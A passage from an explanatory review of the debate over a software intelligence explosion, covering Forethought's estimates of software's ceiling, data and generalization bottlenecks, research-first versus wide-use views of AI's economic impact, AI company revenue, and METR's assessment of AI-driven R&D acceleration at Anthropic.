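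Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,300, or four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 9 × 10^13, or fourteen. The paper lowers the high end to ten because fourteen seems extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude from the first step gives a total of six to sixteen.

Some evidence from AI suggests that the cut could be too small. Forethought's essay on scale-dependent algorithms notes that, in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the changes that turned an early transformer into a modern one should have multiplied to a 3.5-fold gain but together gave only 1.3-fold, about a fifth of the expected gain on a logarithmic scale. The same overlap would reduce fourteen orders of magnitude to about three. It would also reduce the low-end estimate of four, which Davidson and Houlden did not cut, to less than one. But those changes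 were small refinements to a single design, so they are a weak guide to how much gains as different as better data and better coordination would overlap.

The paper acknowledges that most of the entries are guesses and that the total is far larger than any gain on record. For comparison, it cites GPT-2, whose training became about 100 times as efficient in three years. Even the 22,000-fold reduction in pretraining compute between 2012 and 2023, much of which probably depended on growing scale, is only a little over four orders of magnitude.

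The estimate is for getting more capability from the same training compute. Davidson and Houlden think there could be much less room to train an equally capable system with less compute, since nobody could train a human-level system with the computation GPT-4 uses to produce one token. An automated company that shrank its training runs to escape the compute bottleneck would be using up this smaller room for improvement.

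### How returns fall on the way up

A distant ceiling would help little if improvements became much harder to find long before software reached it. Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling:

r after n doublings = r₀ × (1 − n/N)

Here r₀ is the value of r at full automation, and N is the number of doublings from there to the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of those doublings. That fraction is half if r₀ is 2, but only a sixth at Forethought's median of 1.2.

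To see what this means in practice, take Forethought's median values. Software had been doubling every three months, by its estimate, and automation makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. The ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, which Forethought converts to 44 doublings. (It counts four doublings per order of magnitude, though a factor of ten is closer to 3.3.) The length of each later doubling follows from:

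next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The median value of p is 0.3. It is λ from the standard model multiplied by labor's share of the credit for software progress.

With these numbers, r falls below 1 after seven or eight doublings, or about two and a half months. By then a doubling takes just under 10 days, down from 11. Progress then slows, and by the end of the year a doubling takes about 41 days. The table compares this case with nearer and more distant ceilings.

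| Distance to the ceiling | Doublings before progress stops accelerating | Doublings in the first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 4 | 19 |
| 11 orders of magnitude | about 7 | 26 |
| 16 orders of magnitude | about 11 | 31 |
| No ceiling | No limit | Infinitely many, after 11 months |

In the median case, the feedback loop adds only about 16% to the pace at its peak. Nearly all of the speed comes from the one-time jump when automation arrives. The effect is still large, since 26 doublings would have taken six and a half years at the old pace. This is how Forethought reaches its forecast of a roughly 60% chance of more than three years of overall AI progress in one year. But anyone who defines an explosion as sustained acceleration would find very little of one in the median case.

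The steady fall in r is an assumption too, and Davidson and Houlden accept that it could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If r stayed at 1.2 until software reached the ceiling and then dropped to zero, all 44 doublings would take less than nine months. How r declines can therefore matter more than how far software is from the ceiling, and there is no direct evidence about either.

The distance to the ceiling also affects whether acceleration starts. Forethought lowered its estimate of r from 1.7 to 1.2 because, by 2030, software would move about three orders of magnitude closer to a ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, and each order of magnitude would reduce r by 0.17. If the ceiling were only five orders of magnitude away, each would reduce r by 0.34. That would bring r down to about 0.7 by 2030, and software progress would slow as soon as automation arrived.

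Skeptics can also accept that the limit is high but deny that an explosion would get close to it. Davidson and Houlden mention that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt an explosion would last more than one order of magnitude. Erdil and Barnett's main reason is the compute bottleneck, so a higher estimate of the limit doesn't address their objection.

### A brain the size of a honeybee's

More data is the largest item in the table of gains beyond the brain, at 10 to 100,000 times. The estimate is based on the Chinchilla scaling laws, which suggest training a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter. Forethought treats the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses as parameters and counts one data point a second for 30 years, or about 10^9 data points. That is one data point for every 100,000 synapses, so by Chinchilla's standard the brain has had far too little training.

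The formula for loss in the Chinchilla paper shows how large the waste would be:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For the brain's numbers, the second term is 0.007 and the third is 1.24. Almost all the avoidable loss comes from too little data, so a much smaller brain would do nearly as well. The network that matches the brain's loss with the least compute has about 250 million connections and sees about eight times as much data. It would need about 47,000 times less compute than the brain, which is within the four to five orders of magnitude that Forethought reports.

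James Tillman, Davidson's colleague, doubts this estimate. In Forethought's podcast episode on limits to an explosion, he objects that it implies an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. The calculation above gives a much shorter learning time, a few centuries, but it also has the strange implication that a network could match the brain with one 400,000th of its connections.

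There is little reason to trust the formula here. Researchers fitted it to text-predicting transformers with at most about 16 billion parameters. The brain has about 6,000 times that many synapses, works differently, and learns from sights, sounds and its own actions. The rate of one data point a second is also a convention rather than a measurement.

Davidson and Houlden anticipated part of this in 2025, when they acknowledged that the best balance of size and data for a brain might be completely different from Chinchilla's. Their fallback argument is that animals can't live for thousands of years to keep learning, so evolution may have had to make up for scarce data with larger brains. That is a good reason to think that more data would help, but we can't infer from it whether the gain would be 10-fold or 100,000-fold.

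The brain's extra synapses may also not be wasted. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) speculates that having far more parameters than the data seem to require is a route to true generalization. If so, shrinking the brain would remove what makes it such an efficient learner, and the first row of the table could be close to zero. But the same idea would also suggest a way for AI to catch up with human learning, which is the first part of Forethought's distance.

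Removing the largest single guess, which is the one Tillman objects to, leaves gains beyond the brain of about three to nine orders of magnitude and lowers the full distance from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude to 5 to 15. The change is small because Forethought had already taken four orders of magnitude off the top of the range. If Forethought made the same cut to the remaining gains, the top of the full range would fall to 11. Even five orders of magnitude would leave room for a very large change in AI, so Tillman's objection is a reason to expect an explosion to end sooner, but not to rule one out.

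### Where the data would come from

The first three rows of the table, all about data, make up more than half of the gain beyond the brain at both ends of the range. An automated company could get those gains only if it had the data. In Forethought's 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson looks for reasons it might not have it.

Davidson isn't worried about the quantity of training data, because better software gets the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. The quality of the data is harder to keep improving once it matches the best human work, but Davidson notes that AI companies are already close to that point in many areas. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, this difficulty probably has only a small effect on progress.

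AI would also lack data about its own inventions. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written any of that, and a few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough for systems that need many examples to learn. AI could then fall behind people on the methods it created, even if it matched them on older ones. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax." A company could address the problem by having AI write a large and varied set of examples, or by finding algorithms that learn from fewer of them.

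Davidson would be surprised if these data problems together made an explosion take more than twice as long, and he expects progress to accelerate again once the company has dealt with them. But in Forethought's median case, acceleration lasts only for the first seven or so doublings, which is also when AI would be moving away from the methods people have written about. By the time the company had dealt with the data problems, r could already be below 1, too low for progress to accelerate again.

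### Excelling in the lab and failing outside it

If the loop ran a long way inside a data center, AI would become extraordinarily good at AI research and at whatever else its developers could score automatically. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it would still not be superintelligent in general. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. Reed, a former GovAI researcher, warns that the essay's claims are bombastic and often flippant, but the argument is serious.

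Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practice, and that companies lack the material for practicing most things. The internet holds programmers' actual code, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes, referring to the site where programmers share code and to a round of startup funding. Learning a job from descriptions and advice is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed gives the example of Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy guides online. Claude can write about it convincingly but doesn't play it well.

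The usual answer is that AI will learn to need less data. Reed replies that this doesn't help if there is no relevant data at all. He also doesn't think companies can simulate the missing data, because AI in a data center couldn't tell whether it was improving at a task it had never seen done properly, and because some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, no simulation can show which product customers will prefer before they have had the chance to choose.

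Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, takes a similar view. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. He has a commercial interest in this view, since he co-founded a company that builds agents to learn continuously from experience.

Davidson agrees that trained networks generalize badly and that a system fresh from an explosion would not be ready to do every job. But Davidson distinguishes the trained network, which can't go from chess to Go, from the algorithm that trained it, which can learn both. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, yet it also works for mathematics. Unlike evolution, a company could test for this generality deliberately. It could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, check whether the algorithm also learns unfamiliar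 video games or accounting software quickly, and confirm the result on a few real jobs.

The AI would still need experience of each job after that. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. That is plenty for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, but for one that needs 1,000 times as much data, it is equivalent to about four months of one person's experience. So Davidson's answer depends on the explosion producing a very efficient learner. Davidson is unsure whether training from scratch will reach human efficiency, though other routes, such as models that learn while they work, might.

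Reed replies that choosing between two learning algorithms also requires a test, and doubts that AI researchers could tell which one is better at learning real jobs without a varied set of real problems. Davidson thinks that success across very different digital tasks is strong evidence of success outside them. The core of the dispute is whether an algorithm that learns quickly on simulated and digital tasks will also learn quickly on real ones, or whether developers need slow feedback from the world to find one that does.

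The speed of that feedback depends on the field. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, contrasts compiling a program, which returns detailed errors in milliseconds, with ordering a protein from a laboratory. People who agree about r can still disagree about how much trial and error biology or robotics would take. Quinn complains that nobody has good measures of each field's difficulty.

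Reed's main argument is about abilities outside AI research, so it is compatible with a software-only explosion that produces AI that is brilliant at AI research but not much else. But he has also applied it to the explosion itself. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports his view that AI R&D consists of many skills that each take real experience to learn, from running huge computing clusters to coordinating dozens of research projects. This version of the argument is weaker because an AI company does AI research every day, so it can record the work, see where its systems fail and build practice tasks to match. Davidson accepts, though, that collecting such data could delay full automation.

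### The evidence on transfer

Davidson's historical examples are real but selective, because people forget the algorithms that didn't spread to new fields. Chess and Go also have exact rules, so a simulated game is a real game, and AlphaZero never faced the gap between simulation and reality that Reed has in mind. The transformer did spread from text to images, sound and robot control, but it needed a lot of data in each. Its spread shows that an algorithm can work in a new field, but not that it will learn there from a few examples.

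Humans are Davidson's best example, because they learn new jobs from little data. But that ability evolved through hundreds of millions of years of testing in the physical world, a kind of feedback that an isolated data center would lack.

Reed's best evidence comes from SWE-bench, which tests AI on fixing problems in real software projects. The projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept, so a model that scores 80% might produce acceptable work only a little over 40% of the time. Scores therefore exaggerate ability, but they could still track improvement. If maintainers always rejected half, doubling the score would double the useful work. Reed's argument holds only if the rejection rate rises as developers optimize for the score, and a single measurement of that rate can't show whether it does.

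Self-driving cars show how slow real-world learning can be. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that developers followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but needed decades instead of hours, because safety and practical problems slowed each round of learning. Davidson's side can point out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so an algorithm that needs far less data is possible. But the teenager has already had about 16 years of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do.

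There is even less evidence about current training methods. In the 2026 Forethought essay on scale-dependent algorithms, Tillman suggests that reinforcement learning matters mainly because what models learn from it carries over to unfamiliar tasks, but knows of no clear public proposal for measuring this transfer. Davidson thinks the transfer still seems fairly limited. It is also unclear how much past software progress came from better data, so *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* calls for tests that isolate data's contribution.

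In one small result closer to the question, the methods that Claude agents found for Anthropic's AI safety problem didn't transfer cleanly to the company's production-scale models. That was one project, and the difficulty may have been scale. But the methods only had to move from one set of language models to another, a much shorter step than from simulated work to a real factory or hospital.

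## Does AI change the world mainly through research or through wide use?

Reed and Davidson disagree about how well an AI system developed in a data center would handle ordinary jobs at first. Their dispute matters most if companies automate AI research before other work, because an AI that had already learned other jobs would mostly avoid this problem.

On one view, a few companies automate AI research while the rest of the economy changes little, and the resulting systems then solve whatever stands in the way of automating everything else. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation that states this view: "once models can automate AI research itself, that's enough."

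In the wide-use view, AI spreads through ordinary work as it improves. Growth speeds up because the economy gains labor, machines and chips at the same time, and automated research is only one of many causes.

### How much growth comes from research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a March 2025 Epoch AI essay on broad automation that AI will change the world mainly through wide use. They start from the growth of US labor productivity (output per hour of work) between 1988 and 2022. The table shows their breakdown of that growth, with rounded shares.

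| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private R&D | 0.2 | 10% |
| Public R&D | 0.2 | 10% |
| Better management, learning by doing, the spread of known methods and similar gains | 0.4 | 20% |
| More capital per worker | about 0.95 | 50% |
| Everything else | about 0.15 | 10% |
| Total | 1.9 | 100% |

R&D of both kinds therefore explains only about a fifth of the growth. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, which is the same five-to-one ratio as their contributions to growth.

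Erdil and Barnett think AI would create more value in ordinary jobs than if it were used only for R&D. A 1% increase in labor raises US output by about 0.6%, which they think is probably around five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. They accept that AI used only for R&D would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

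They anticipate the objection that these figures understate research's contribution because its benefits spread to people who didn't pay for it. They answer that even if R&D caused all the productivity growth that labor and capital don't explain, its effect on output would be about half of labor's.

A harder problem is that growth accounting credits investment with gains that also depended on research. When a hospital buys its first MRI scanner, the purchase counts as capital, but somebody had to invent the scanner. The 20% therefore doesn't measure how much growth would disappear without R&D.

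Past shares also don't limit what a much larger research workforce could do. If R&D contributed ten times as much and nothing else changed, productivity would grow by 5.5% a year instead of 1.9%, and R&D's share would rise from about a fifth to almost three quarters. Whether a larger workforce could contribute that much depends on diminishing returns and on how much research can happen in parallel. Erdil and Barnett can reply that AI would multiply ordinary labor too. The historical shares support their view only if AI expands both kinds of work by similar proportions, which is part of the dispute.

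### What automating a researcher requires

Their second argument is that AI able to replace researchers could already have replaced many other workers. Erdil and Barnett took a standard list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six of them by abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others involved tasks such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning long studies. When they had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, it also classed much of the work as needing physical presence or complex use of a computer.

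This is good evidence about medicine, but AI research doesn't involve handling tissue samples. For AI research, the argument has to rest on skills such as planning, coordinating and working in a large, messy body of code. Erdil made this argument to Patel in April 2025, saying that the tests on which AI did well had compact problems and clear scores, while real researchers get vague instructions. A person who passes such tests probably has the other skills too, but we can't assume that of an AI system.

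Erdil and his colleagues rely on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for AI, and the reverse. Evolution had much longer to improve people's movement and everyday planning than their chess or mathematics. In a recorded conversation, Erdil and Barnett use chess as an example. Computers needed about five orders of magnitude of improvement in computing power and software to go from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion. People's brains differ far less than that, so evolution can't have optimized them much for chess. Skills that nearly everyone has, such as assembling furniture, should be harder for AI to match.

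But the paradox can also support the research-first picture. Coding and mathematics are recent, rare skills, so AI should master them early, and AI research uses a lot of both. Erdil and Barnett's argument is right only if AI research depends so much on common skills that it can't be automated until AI has taken over many other jobs.

In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that AI can change a job without doing all of it. If AI does 90% of the work of ten travel agents, one person can do the rest. The same is true of research, so AI could make researchers far more productive well before it could replace them.

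### Scaling everything at once

Erdil, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu have a financial interest in this argument. In April 2025 they announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data for automating jobs. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, they bet that most of AI's value will come from ordinary labor and put the potential market at $18 trillion a year in US wages, or $60 trillion worldwide. Erdil and Barnett had published their essay the month before, so their belief may have led them to start the company, but the founders now profit if AI developers share it. Patel, who interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu, is an investor in Mechanize.

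In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu compares talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion." Engines did become much more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed as well, and growth depended on all of them. Erdil gives the example of Edison, who tested many filaments to find one that worked well in a light bulb, and then had to build power stations and lines because American homes had no electricity.

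Patel objects that the obvious difference between 1750 and today is technology. Besiroglu answers that invention and investment advance together. For example, nobody in 2005 had a design for a 2025 solar panel, because companies learned to make better panels partly by making them.

This is why the two expect explosive growth without an explosion in software. Erdil puts the effect on output of a 1% increase in capital at about 0.3%, half that of labor. On those figures:

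- Doubling labor alone multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.
- Doubling capital alone multiplies it by 2^0.3, or about 1.2.
- Doubling both multiplies it by 2^0.9, or about 1.9.

Adding R&D, at the essay's implied figure of about 0.12, brings the total to 2^1.02, or slightly more than 2. Each doubling of inputs then more than doubles what the economy can reinvest, so growth accelerates. Today people are the input that investment can't multiply, and AI workers would remove that limit. The numbers are too rounded for such a small margin above 2 to prove anything, but learning by doing would widen the margin. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss growth of 30% a year, which would double an economy in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

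Erdil expected that in about 2045 AI would become able to do literally everything a remote worker does, and Besiroglu expected this somewhat earlier. Their forecasts rested on Besiroglu's estimate that AI had gained roughly one major new ability for every three orders of magnitude of training compute. He estimated that compute could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centers, power plants and chip factories took a sizable share of world output. That would be enough for about one more major ability, and AI still lacked several, including agency and persistence on long tasks.

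Patel asks why AI systems wouldn't instead build their own fast-growing robot economy in a desert. Erdil finds this much more plausible than a software-only explosion, but inefficient, because chipmakers depend on suppliers all over the world and AI companies collect useful data when many people use their systems. Even if a small, separate economy could sustain the feedback loop, companies would probably get further by using the existing economy.

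### Value and order

Someone could accept nearly all of this and still expect AI research to come first. In Erdil's own example, Edison had a working light bulb before most homes had electricity, though much of the value came from wiring the homes. Likewise, research could account for a small part of AI's total economic value and still determine how capable AI is when it reaches everyone else.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, makes this distinction. Besides the reasons Chan and colleagues give for early automation, such as companies' detailed data on their own work, it points out that:

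- The first AI workers may be expensive, so companies would use them to replace people with very high salaries, including AI researchers.
- Research rewards the best ideas more than it punishes mistakes. An AI system that is sometimes brilliant and often wrong could help a research team long before anyone would let it perform surgery.
- Few regulations require a person to do AI research.
- AI companies choose what to automate first, so their expectation that research will come early could partly fulfill itself.

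Under the salary argument, research may be automated only shortly before other work. Suppose a researcher costs $1,000 an hour, an accountant costs $60, and the price of an AI worker able to do either job falls tenfold a year. AI would become cheaper than the accountant about 15 months after it became cheaper than the researcher. That is very little time for an economy to change, but even a lead that short could matter a great deal, because in Forethought's median case software doubles 26 times in the first year after full automation.

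In favor of wide use, Erdil and Barnett argue that a company has less reason to spend AI labor on research than on work that customers pay for, because others learn from its research and it captures only part of the benefit. This argument is weaker for AI research than for most science, because an AI company can keep a new training method secret and sell the better model itself.

The answer also depends on timing. Patel asked how likely a software-only explosion would be if artificial general intelligence, AI that broadly matches human abilities, arrived in 2027. "Quite high," Besiroglu said, because the number of chips wouldn't have grown much by then, so software must have contributed much of the progress. Besiroglu's doubts about an explosion are therefore closely tied to expecting such AI to be decades away. Someone who expects it soon can accept much of Besiroglu's reasoning and still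 think an explosion is likely.

Proponents don't think the software loop is the strongest one. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* gives it about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips and about 80% for one in which AI helps to produce more of them. Proponents focus on software because that loop could start soonest, which is compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's focusing on the physical economy because it could go furthest.

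The Forum post still concludes that automated AI research will more likely than not be "the main game." One reason is that a country that automated research on AI, chips and weapons could gain more power than one that automated ordinary jobs, even if its economy grew less.

### One model with both loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research and the wider economy together, with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one research field makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

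The two loops can accelerate progress together even if each would fade out alone, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 units of software progress lead, through automated research, to another 6 units, then 3.6, and so on, approaching a total of 25. Now suppose the first 10 units also raise economic output enough to pay for chips that bring another 5, and later rounds do the same in proportion. The second round is then 11 units and the third is 12.1, so progress accelerates.

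To find out which side of the line an economy is on, the model needs labor's share of income, the strength of diminishing returns in each field of technology, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. In a plain-language column, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, report three main results from historical data:

- If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth.
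- Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate.
- Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns have diminished much more slowly in hardware than in other sectors.

In another calculation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

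These thresholds are low partly because the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, so work that only people can do never becomes a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but show that growth could still explode if AI took over new tasks fast enough. They also note that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach very high growth, and describe their result as "a statement about possibility." Two of the four researchers have ties to one side of the debate. Davidson works at Forethought, and Anton Korinek, who did this research at the University of Virginia, has since moved to the Anthropic Institute.

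The model supports the research-first picture in one respect, because automating a task in hardware research has a much larger effect than automating one in ordinary production. But chips and output grow along with software in the model, and the six-year example needs some automation everywhere, so it doesn't describe a software-only explosion. Under the 13% result, explosive growth can even begin before AI can do all the work in any field, including AI research. The results therefore fit a mixture best, in which automated research drives much of the growth and the wider economy pays for the chips.

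### The 2025 predictions and the evidence of 2026

In the recorded conversation, Erdil said he had underestimated AI companies' revenue, and that this was probably the most informative development of the previous year, more relevant than progress in mathematics. In 2023 he had thought leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year within a decade. By 2025 he found OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion by 2029 plausible.

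Revenue has grown even faster than that. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), and another $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic alone therefore passed the lower of Erdil's two figures in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the company's annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

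Besiroglu had set a higher threshold, telling Patel that $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI wouldn't change his mind much, but that $500 billion would. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Sacra's estimate of Anthropic's revenue rose from $65 billion to $80 billion between July and October. If Anthropic kept growing at that percentage rate, it would reach $500 billion in a little over two years.

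The sums are still small next to the work that AI might replace. The two companies' combined annualized revenue is about $130 billion, roughly 0.2% of the $60 trillion that Mechanize's founders estimate the world pays its workers each year. Revenue understates the work done if AI is cheaper than people. But even if AI did that work at a tenth of the human cost, the share would be only about 2%, well short of the 13% in Davidson and colleagues' model.

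Automation seems to be much further along in AI research than in the wider economy, since Anthropic says AI leads 26% of its R&D work. A share of tasks at one company isn't directly comparable with a share of the world's wages, and it would be fairer to compare AI research with other jobs done on a computer. Still, the gap is large, and Erdil and Barnett predicted the opposite order. Their prediction was about full automation, though, which Anthropic hasn't reached.

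Erdil and Barnett's case looks stronger on the question of value, since AI companies earn their money from customers who mostly do something other than AI research. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, helped by coding agents and ChatGPT Work. Their earlier advice that AI companies build agents for ordinary office work instead of "Nobel Laureate"-level reasoners now looks sound.

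The success of coding agents is harder to count as evidence for one side. Erdil and Barnett had classed coding as abstract reasoning, the kind of skill they thought people overrated. Coding is ordinary work at a bank or a retailer, but it is also a large part of AI research, so an AI company that improves its coding agent for customers also improves a tool for its own research.

AI's ability to persist on long tasks has also improved faster than expected, at least where a computer can check the result. Patel cited a trend in which METR's time horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, they would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, well short of METR's latest figure of up to 27 hours.

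Revenue growth has recently been less steady. Sacra reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't change between September and November. A few months can't establish a trend, but AI use may spread more slowly than growth in early 2026 suggested.

The economic loop doesn't yet pay for itself everywhere, either. Nolan reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter. Even so, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year, according to figures cited by Davidson and colleagues. If AI companies automate their research while that continues, software and chips will be improving together, and it will be hard to tell how much of any acceleration comes from software alone.

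## What the speed-up inside AI companies shows

The most direct evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research comes from one company. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR researchers examined Anthropic from the inside, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

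The finding covers well-specified tasks, meaning tasks whose results someone can grade. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team wasn't unanimous.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

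### Where the figure of two comes from

The main public evidence of a speed-up is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. It covers error in each model's score, but not uncertainty from the choice of models or of scale. The index has no natural unit, so its designers have to decide how much harder the top tasks are than the ones below them. Other assumptions about the spread of difficulty give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

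The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason, according to METR, is that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make 1.9 too high. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make 1.4 a poor guide to its progress. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster.

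In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it.

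METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

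### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could describe the redacted material only in general terms. The material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

These are close to the details that proponents and skeptics most need. Estimates of algorithmic progress would help measure r, and details of bottlenecks might show how much a shortage of compute slows researchers. Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, so outside readers can't check the 80% figure.

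Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the disagreement.

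METR's information was also limited. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, and midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labor

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast. This speed-up, called uplift, is how much faster people work with AI help than without it. Cotra estimates it in three steps.

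The first separates software from training compute. Models improve through both, and METR found no faster growth in training compute, so software has to supply all of the extra progress:

software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ software's share of past progress

If software supplied two thirds of past progress on a logarithmic scale, doubling the overall pace requires software progress to be 2.5 times as fast as before. If it supplied half, the figure is 3. These figures match Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. Other published growth rates give similar results. Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute. If software gains are threefold a year, software's share of progress is about 42% and the required speed-up is about 3.4 times. With Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain, the required speed-up is about 2.6 times.

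In the second step, Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 1. Software progress is then proportional to the square root of labor, so a speed-up of 2.5 requires 6.25 times the labor and a speed-up of 3 requires 9 times. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it, Cotra widens the range of software speed-ups to 2–3, which requires 4–9 times the labor.

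The table shows how far the result moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Software speed-up | Labor uplift needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case: overall pace doubles, all because of AI; software supplied two thirds of past progress; labor and compute count equally; σ is 1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Overall pace rises only 1.4-fold | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Overall pace rises threefold | 4 | 16 |
| AI causes only a 1.7-fold speed-up | 2.1 | 4.2 |
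| Software supplied half of past progress | 3 | 9 |
| Labor counts for two thirds of research effort | 2.5 | 4 |
| Labor counts for one third | 2.5 | 16 |
| σ is 0.71 instead of 1 | 2.5 | 11 |

Based on METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. A σ of 0.5 with equal weights would rule out the starting case, since it caps software progress at twice the old pace. So either compute limits research less severely than those values imply, or AI has sped up software less than Cotra thinks.

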